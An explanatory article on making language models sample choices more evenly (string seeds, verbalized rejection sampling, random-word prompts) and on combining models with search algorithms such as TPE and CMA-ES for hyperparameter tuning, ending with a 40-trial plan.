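Another approach, from *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), is to tell the model to write a random string of characters and then manipulate it to make the choice. A common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after a division. For the string "k7Qz", the codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 65, and reading that as 0.65 in the worked table selects a dropout rate of 0.3.

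The method can work even if the string isn't very random, because adding many uneven characters together evens out the result. Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the error for M equally likely options, where M is a prime number. If the characters are independent, the total-variation distance between the choices and an even spread is at most

½ √(M − 1) × (2d_1) × (2d_2) × … × (2d_n)

plus an error that shrinks as the number of calls grows. Here n is the length of the string, and d_i measures how far character i is from giving every remainder equally often. As long as most of the d values are below one half, each extra character tends to shrink the product. With five options and a distance of 0.3 for every character, a string of 20 characters brings it below 0.0001. Characters that a model writes do depend on one another, but a separate proof shows that a suitable way of scrambling the string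 can cope with this.

The experiments covered five models and five kinds of choice with stated odds, from a fair coin to nine unequal options. The string reduced the error in 24 of the 25 combinations, by 51 to 99 per cent. The exception was QwQ-32B on the fair coin, where the error was already very small. Misaki and Akiba did not test hyperparameters, but they also report more varied answers, without a loss of quality, on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

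These results can be reconciled with Gu and colleagues' finding that models favoured certain values when asked to pick their own seed for a random-number program. A seed is usually a short number, and a model can strongly favour one, whereas a long string gives the sampling software dozens of tokens at which the outcome can change. Because the variation comes from sampling, the string method can't work at temperature zero, where the model would write nearly the same string every time. A number from outside the model avoids this problem and is safer when available.

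### Verbalized rejection sampling

In verbalized rejection sampling, a program proposes an answer at random and the model only decides whether to keep it. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted it from classical rejection sampling, a method for drawing from a distribution P with the help of a simpler distribution Q. It repeats these steps:

1. A program draws a value x from Q.
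2. The prompt describes P and Q in words and gives x.
3. The model reasons and answers T to accept x or F to reject it.
4. The program keeps x if the answer is T and otherwise starts again.

In the classical version, the probability of accepting x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), so that A(x) never exceeds 1. Suppose the answer should be 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, and Q is a fair coin. M is then 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The method accepts every 0 and about 43 per cent of the 1s. Of every 100 proposals, it keeps about 50 zeros and 21 ones, and 21 out of 71 is 30 per cent.

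Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 such coins, with the probability of a 1 ranging from 0 to 100 per cent in one-point steps. They collected 100 answers per coin and tried four ways of describing the odds. When Llama 3.1 70B chose directly, its errors across all 101 coins added up to 19.81 on average, or about 0.20 per coin. With rejection sampling, the total was 6.08, or about 0.06 per coin. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.03, because 100 flips rarely match the odds exactly. The other three models also improved, and in most cases the error fell by more than half.

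This is surprising because accepting a 1 with a probability of 43 per cent is a biased coin flip, which models do badly. The wording of the prompt explains part of the improvement. When the researchers always proposed a 1, so that no randomness came from outside, the total error was 11.86, between the other two results. The model usually calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, but instructions to calculate it properly made the full method slightly worse, with a total error of 7.36.

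Most of the remaining improvement probably comes from the algorithm. The program's coin supplies much of the randomness, and for one of the two values the model only has to accept every time, which it does reliably. If the model's acceptance probability for the other value is off by at most c, the final error is at most

qMc / (1 − qMc)

where q is the share of proposals that have that other value. In the example, qM is 0.7, so a bias of 0.2 leads to an error of at most 0.16, while choosing directly with the same bias could be off by the full 0.2. The advantage disappears as the odds approach certainty.

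Rejection sampling adds little for dropout rates once the model has stated its probabilities, because the program can draw directly from the worked table with no further calls and no bias. With rejection sampling, if the program proposed the table's five rates equally often, the model would have to judge an average of 1.75 proposals for every one it kept. The method may be more useful when a model can judge a proposal but can't list all the options, such as complete network designs. Nobody appears to have tested this, since the experiments by Xiao and colleagues covered coin flips and a few related distributions.

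### What the stated probabilities describe

Even perfect sampling doesn't help if the distribution is wrong. In the ten-prompt comparison, the distributions GPT-4o described were almost exactly right, but the prompts had given it the odds. A user who asks about dropout rates doesn't provide any odds, so the model has to get them from somewhere other than the prompt.

The probabilities a model gives may come from how often each option appears in text. Zhang and colleagues asked models to list all the US states with a probability for each, then compared the averages over ten trials with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for equal probabilities. The researchers count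 this as a success because they want to recover what the base model learned.

If the probabilities work the same way for dropout rates, a probability of 0.35 next to a rate of 0.2 means that about a third of similar programs use that rate, not that it has a 35 per cent chance of being the best. Sampling from the table would then reproduce common practice, including any bad choices, more closely than single answers do.

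A user can instead ask, "For each rate, estimate the probability that it gives the highest accuracy on new data, given 500 training images and 200 epochs." The model's probabilities may still mostly reflect how popular each rate is. If they don't shift sensibly when the task facts change, weighting all the plausible rates equally is just as reasonable as using them.

### Long lists

Current models can list five or ten answers fairly easily, but they make mistakes in much longer lists. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 random values in one reply, the models often gave the wrong number of values. Some lists repeated a pattern every ten values, so they looked evenly spread even though they were predictable. The first values, taken across lists from different calls, also didn't follow the requested distribution. Someone who asks for a list of dropout rates and always takes the first is therefore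 likely to get the model's usual choice again.

To get a few dozen answers, the user can ask for five, then keep asking for five more in the same conversation. In the tests on questions with many correct answers, this version of verbalized sampling found 71 per cent of those answers, slightly more than separate calls did.

Getting hundreds of different answers requires a prompt that keeps changing. Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, use a program to insert random words as the model writes. The program puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the request, drawing the noun from 2,000 common ones. It also starts each sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word, for the model to continue. For a request for topics in world history, "food" and "Pas" led to "Pasta and the silk road". A model then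 corrects the grammar.

When asked 1,000 times for five interesting battlefields, GPT-5.1 named only 19 different ones in total with the ordinary prompt, all in Europe and America, but 1,307 from around the world when the prompt included random words. All of the answers to the ordinary prompt were relevant to the request, as were about 98 per cent of those with random words. In a test on brainstorming topics, newer models repeated themselves more than older ones with ordinary prompts, but adding random words helped them more.

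Random words have a much smaller advantage over verbalized sampling when the list is short. Luo and colleagues ran 100 open-ended requests from NoveltyBench five times each and counted how often all five answers were clearly different. This happened for 95 per cent of requests with random words, 85 per cent with verbalized sampling and 15 per cent with ordinary prompts. When five different people wrote the answers, all five were different for 82 per cent of requests.

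How long a list can grow also depends on the subject. After 1,000 runs, the number of distinct ideas for advertising campaigns was still rising almost as fast as at the start, but growth had slowed for fashion accessories, which have fewer valid answers. Dropout rates have even fewer, with only 11 between 0.1 and 0.6 in steps of 0.05. After listing those, a model can only repeat itself, use finer steps or leave the sensible range.

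Long lists are more useful for ideas, such as ways to change a training program. The random words would need adapting, because three random letters at the start of a line of Python will usually break it, and "food" has little to do with neural networks. Instead, the user could list parts to change, such as the optimizer, the data augmentation or the order of the layers, and a program could pick one at random. This version is untested. Luo and colleagues measured only whether answers were relevant and different, and deliberately left users to judge which ones were useful.

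### Settings that depend on each other

The worked draw covers one setting, but most programs have several, and their best values can depend on one another. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the weights should change, so it often works well with a higher learning rate. Suppose a model considers two learning rates and two batch sizes and would give the four combinations these invented probabilities:

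| | Batch size 32 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the user asks about each setting separately, the model should give each learning rate and each batch size a probability of 0.5. A program that draws the two settings independently then produces each combination a quarter of the time. Half of its draws are combinations the model rates as poor matches, instead of one in ten, and some training runs that use them may fail.

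The prompt should ask for complete configurations, each with a probability, and the program should sample a whole configuration at once. Alternatively, the program can sample the batch size first and then ask for learning rates that suit it, which takes an extra model call but keeps each list short.

Neither approach covers combinations of many settings well. Five settings with four values each have 1,024 combinations, and a list of ten configurations includes less than 1 per cent of them. The model will probably fill the list with familiar combinations, such as a learning rate of 0.001 with a batch size of 32 and a dropout rate of 0.2. Ten different configurations may still share a dropout rate, so it also helps to check how much each setting varies.

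## Checking unusual outputs and handing numbers to a search algorithm

A wider set of configurations usually includes more bad ones. A script can reject many of these without training a network, so the cheapest checks should come first:

| Check | Typical cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and type | Almost nothing | A dropout rate of 1.5, or the word "low" in place of a number | Poor values inside the range |
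| Duplicates | Almost nothing | A configuration that the user has already tried | New but poor configurations |
| Does the code run? | Seconds | Syntax errors, layers whose sizes don't match | Memory failures at full size, failure to learn |
| Short trial | Minutes | Running out of memory, a network that hardly learns | Settings that start well and finish badly |
| Full trial with several seeds | Hours | Overfitting, good scores due to luck | Differences smaller than the noise |

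### Range, type and duplicates

A fixed format for the model's answer prevents some errors. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes LLMTuna, a tuning program that turns the list of settings into a form for the model to fill in. The model returns JSON with one value per setting, which a script can check against the allowed ranges.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested such a check in their study of tabular data, where the language model's proposals hadn't improved accuracy on held-out data. Their filter rejected unknown classifiers, out-of-range numbers and values of the wrong type before they used up a trial. To test it, the researchers corrupted 40 per cent of the proposals on three datasets. The filter rejected 38 per cent of all proposals, so it caught nearly all the corrupted ones. Failed trials fell from 1.5 per run to none, and wasted evaluation time fell from 13.2 to 8.8 seconds.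 Accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent because the search keeps only its best result, which is never a broken configuration.

When proposals were not deliberately corrupted, the filter rejected at most 0.2 per cent of them from any of seven models, so it is a low-effort precaution that ordinary requests will rarely need. It may be more useful with prompts that push a model towards unusual values, but nobody appears to have tested this. The allowed range needs to be wide enough, since a filter that accepts only dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.3 would reject a good rate of 0.5.

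A duplicate check on settings only has to compare numbers. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) compares whole programs by splitting the code into short overlapping runs of tokens. It divides the number of runs two programs share by the number that appear in either, and rejects a new program if the result is above about 0.9. This works for network designs but would treat two classifiers that differ only in their dropout rate as duplicates. A deliberate repeat with a new random seed is not a duplicate.

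### From running code to a full trial

Khalid and colleagues ran each generated network in an isolated environment and checked that Python could parse the code, that the network could be built, and that it could process a batch of dummy data. Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, added three checks. The output had to have the right number of categories, the error had to pass back through the network, and one training step had to run. These checks take seconds. About half of the generated networks failed in the first study, and about nine-tenths failed in the second.

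A short trial uses real data at full batch size, so it also catches memory failures and unstable training. An agent can repair some of these problems. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), agents made 64 attempts to fix crashed experiments, and 52 worked the first time. After a repair, the user should check that the intended settings are still in place, because an agent may fix a memory failure by shrinking the batch.

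Short trials are less reliable for ranking settings. Dropout tends to slow learning at first and help later, when the network would otherwise overfit, so a one-epoch trial favours low rates. A short trial should therefore rule out only clear failures. Testing a dropout rate fairly requires a full trial, and repeating it with other seeds shows how much of a good score was luck.

### When to stop prompting

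Once a script can score the results and there is time for a few dozen trials, a search algorithm usually finds better numbers than another prompt would. The language model can still choose the structure, such as which layers the network has and whether it uses dropout.

Li's experiments give some support for this split. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. They proposed a few base designs at a time, and a program expanded the promising ones by varying the numbers. The choice of architecture explained 94 per cent of the variance in the results, and the settings within an architecture explained the other 6 per cent. On a second dataset, architecture explained 75 per cent. These shares depend on which architectures the agents tried. One pretrained video network was far better than the alternatives on the first dataset, and all of the top 100 experiments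 used it.

Separating structure from numbers also avoids a particular mistake. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, points out that a good structure can look bad because the model guessed its numbers badly. Let F(s) be the score of structure s with its best numbers, and let Δ(s) be the amount it loses with the model's guesses. A search that uses the guesses rejects a better structure A in favour of B whenever

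Δ(A) − Δ(B) > F(A) − F(B)

Suppose network A reaches 90 per cent accuracy after tuning but only 84 per cent with the guessed settings, while network B reaches 88 and 87 per cent. The guessed settings lower A's accuracy by 6 points and B's by 1. That 5-point difference outweighs A's 2-point advantage after tuning, so the search keeps B, the worse network.

In Gallego's method, the model writes a program with gaps for the numbers. For each gap, it gives a lower and upper bound, a type (such as whole number or power of two) and a suggested value. A search algorithm then tunes the numbers, starting from the suggested values. The method compares program structures only after this tuning. In one test, the programs controlled players who had to gather apples and clean a shared river. One program had the worst score before tuning, −0.10, and the best afterwards, 0.582. A search based on untuned scores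 discarded this program in favor of one that peaked at 0.480.

The comparison favours the new method because it could evaluate each structure about 100 times, and the ordinary search evaluated each only once. In these tests, an evaluation took seconds, while a call to the model took minutes. With five-minute training runs, 100 trials for each of ten structures would take about three and a half days. For such cases, Gallego recommends an algorithm that needs fewer trials.

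### Three ways to search

Random search draws every setting from its range without using earlier results. This means it can't get stuck near a default and all its trials can run at once, but it doesn't get better at choosing settings as trials accumulate. Learning rates should normally be drawn on a logarithmic scale, so that values between 0.0001 and 0.001 are as likely as those between 0.001 and 0.01.

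Bayesian optimization predicts a score μ(x) for each untried configuration x, with an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to try the configuration with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose a dropout rate of 0.2 has a predicted accuracy of 81 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.5 points, and a rate of 0.45 has 80 per cent with an uncertainty of 3. With κ at 1, the totals are 81.5 and 83, so the search tries 0.45. This rule gives it a reason to leave familiar values.

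CMA-ES moves a bell-shaped distribution of settings towards the better results. It tracks the distribution's centre, its overall width (the step size) and a covariance matrix, which records which settings should change together, such as batch size and learning rate. CMA-ES typically needs tens to hundreds of trials.

### The autoresearch comparison

Ferreira and colleagues compared such algorithms with language models on Karpathy's autoresearch task, which also produced the earlier figures on how narrowly a model varied its settings. The task was to tune a language model with about 50 million parameters to minimize the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte of unseen text.

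The researchers tested nine methods: four classical ones, four that relied on a language model, and a hybrid called Centaur. All of them tuned the same 14 settings, except one that edited the training code. The 24-hour limit on each run didn't include the time the language models took to respond.

| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
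| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code editing by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimization with decision trees) | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code editing by Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |

Without CMA-ES, language models that chose the 14 settings did about as well as random search or worse. Editing the code worked better, especially with the stronger model.

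Centaur combines the search algorithm CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In about 30 per cent of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with CMA-ES's centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can accept the proposal or replace it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced it every time. CMA-ES uses the result to update its search either way, so a good replacement also improves its later proposals.

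In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 on the GPU and a total batch size of 133,143. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two, which suit the way GPUs handle memory and arithmetic. The trial set a new best score for that run. The model's preference for conventional values was useful here because the convention has a technical reason. However, the model also changed a learning rate and the network's attention pattern in the same trial, so it's unclear how much the rounding contributed to the score. A user can also get round values without a language model by restricting the search algorithm to powers of two.

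The evidence for the hybrid is mixed. Its lead over TPE with the Qwen model was much smaller than the variation between TPE's runs. The lead with Opus 4.6 was larger, but it came from only three runs, and the best single run of plain CMA-ES reached 0.9741. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model's proposals made up 32 per cent of the trials and produced 25 per cent of the improvements, so they were no more likely to yield an improvement than those of CMA-ES.

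Giving the language model more control worsened the results. When the Qwen model controlled 80 per cent of the trials, the score was 0.9902 (lower is better), hardly better than the starting configuration's 0.991.

### Searching unknown functions

A language model may know which learning rates usually work, but that knowledge doesn't help it minimize an unfamiliar function. Redko and colleagues tested this by asking three models to minimize unidentified functions, showing them only the allowed range and the results of their earlier guesses. The models and the search algorithm CMA-ES each had 50 trials per problem.

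The table gives averages over the three models. Coverage is the size of a circle or ball around all the tried points, relative to the size of the search area. It measures how far a search spread, although there may be large gaps between the points.

| Problems | Wins for the model | Wins for CMA-ES | Coverage, model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 formulas with many low points | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
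| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test problems, two settings | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard test problems, five settings | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The models did well on the formulas, where searching downhill from almost any starting point soon leads to a good point. They did worse when good points were isolated or there were more settings. More trials didn't help. With five settings, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 problems after 50 trials, but on only 5 after 100.

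To see how the models chose points, the researchers gave them the results for ten random ones and asked for five more. The next guess was always closest to the best of the ten, even when the prompt ended with an instruction to optimize like Bayesian optimization. The models' reasoning described small changes around the best point, as if following a slope.

The largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did search widely on the formulas. It covered 71 per cent of the area, more than CMA-ES, and won 89 of the 100 problems.

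A model can avoid most of this weakness by using a search algorithm as a tool. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, built an agent that can get proposals from a Bayesian optimizer, then accept or change them. On disguised test functions, the agent performed about as well as Ax, an established classical optimizer. Centaur and LLAMBO did much worse even with Claude Opus 4.8, and sometimes did worse than points spread evenly over the range. On neural network tuning tasks where the prompt described the networks, the agent and LLAMBO started well, but Ax had nearly caught up by the end.

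### When there are only a few trials

Prior knowledge matters most when there are few trials to learn from. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 30 machine-learning projects with only five trials each. It scores each method from −1 to 1, where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the project's published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407, while the best of three classical methods averaged 0.018.

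The benchmark exaggerates this advantage because it scores the fifth configuration instead of the best of the five. An agent can choose a safe setting for its last trial, while random search still picks one at random. The agents also had access to the training logs, which the classical methods did not. Even so, five trials give a search algorithm little to learn from. Optuna's versions of TPE and Gaussian-process optimization choose their first ten trials at random by default. With fewer than about ten trials, it is reasonable to start with a sensible default and then try a few suggestions from a strong model.

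### Retraining the model

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so each new conversation starts with the same preferences. Retraining can change those preferences. Uzun and colleagues tried this with channel width, the number of feature maps that a layer of an image network produces. Programmers usually set it to a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256.

To get examples, the researchers used a program that replaced some of AlexNet's widths with values between 4 and 1,025 and adjusted the neighbouring layers to fit. This gave 1,129 networks that passed the checks. The researchers then fine-tuned OlympicCoder-7B, a coding model with seven billion parameters, to turn a weaker network into a stronger one. Over 22 rounds, the model wrote new networks, a program trained the valid ones for one epoch, and the successful ones became further training examples.

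Only 20 of the 220 generated networks were valid. The best accuracy after one epoch on CIFAR-100 rose from 25.0 to 31.1 per cent, and 40.9 per cent of the widths were not powers of two. The best network had widths of 64, 99, 256 and 1,536.

This doesn't show that unusual widths work better. Fewer than 1% of the whole numbers between 4 and 1,025 are powers of two, so the model may have learned irregular widths simply from seeing them in its examples. Most of the widths it wrote were still powers of two, perhaps because it kept its old preference or copied them from the network in the prompt. The study used one dataset and didn't compare the results with random search, and one-epoch accuracy may not predict the final result.

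The retrained model still depended on its prompt. When the researchers removed the task description and accuracy target, only 9 of the 220 networks it generated ran, and five of those were for the wrong dataset.

Fine-tuning also takes much more work and equipment than a new prompt. The user needs a model with downloadable weights, a suitable GPU, many checked examples, and time to repeat the fine-tuning and test the results. More rounds don't always help. Khalid and colleagues retrained a similar model for 22 rounds, and the share of its networks that were valid rose from 44 per cent to a peak of 74.5 per cent before falling to 41.8 per cent, although average accuracy after one epoch rose from 28 to 49 per cent. The effort could make sense for a team that generates thousands of networks, but hardly for someone tuning one classifier.

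### A plan for 40 trials

Suppose a user has 5,000 labelled photographs and wants to tune a classifier that takes ten minutes to train. Forty trials take just under seven hours. The user sets aside some photographs for a final test and others for comparing trials, then chooses wide ranges: dropout rates from 0 to 0.6, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, and batch sizes of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. The program reads all three settings from a file, so the search can change them without editing the code.

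| Trials | What to run |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The default configuration with three different seeds |
| 4–9 | Three network structures from the language model, each with two sets of numbers |
| 10–34 | TPE on the best structure so far |
| 35–40 | The three best configurations, with two new seeds each |

The first three trials all use a dropout rate of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 32. Suppose they reach accuracies of 81.2, 80.6 and 81.5 per cent. Their average is 81.1, and a difference of less than about one point could easily be noise.

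For trials 4 to 9, the user describes the data and these results to the language model and asks for three different structures. Each structure must pass the range, duplicate and code checks before it uses a trial. Trying each one with two sets of numbers makes it less likely that one bad guess eliminates a good structure. If none of the three clearly beats the original network, the search continues with the original.

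TPE then runs 25 trials, starting from any existing results for the chosen structure. CMA-ES would be a poorer fit for so few trials. TPE's initial random trials are useful because they test values far from the default. If several of the best results lie at the edge of a range, such as a dropout rate near 0.6, the user should widen that range while there are trials left.

The last six trials check whether high scores in the search were due to luck. Suppose the top configuration scored 82.9 per cent in the search but only 81.8 and 81.6 when repeated, while another scored 82.6 in the search and 82.7 and 82.4 when repeated. The user should compare the repeats, because the search selected these configurations for their high original scores. The second configuration averages 82.6 per cent in its repeats, about 1.5 points above the default, so the user chooses it and runs it once on the photographs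 set aside for the final test.
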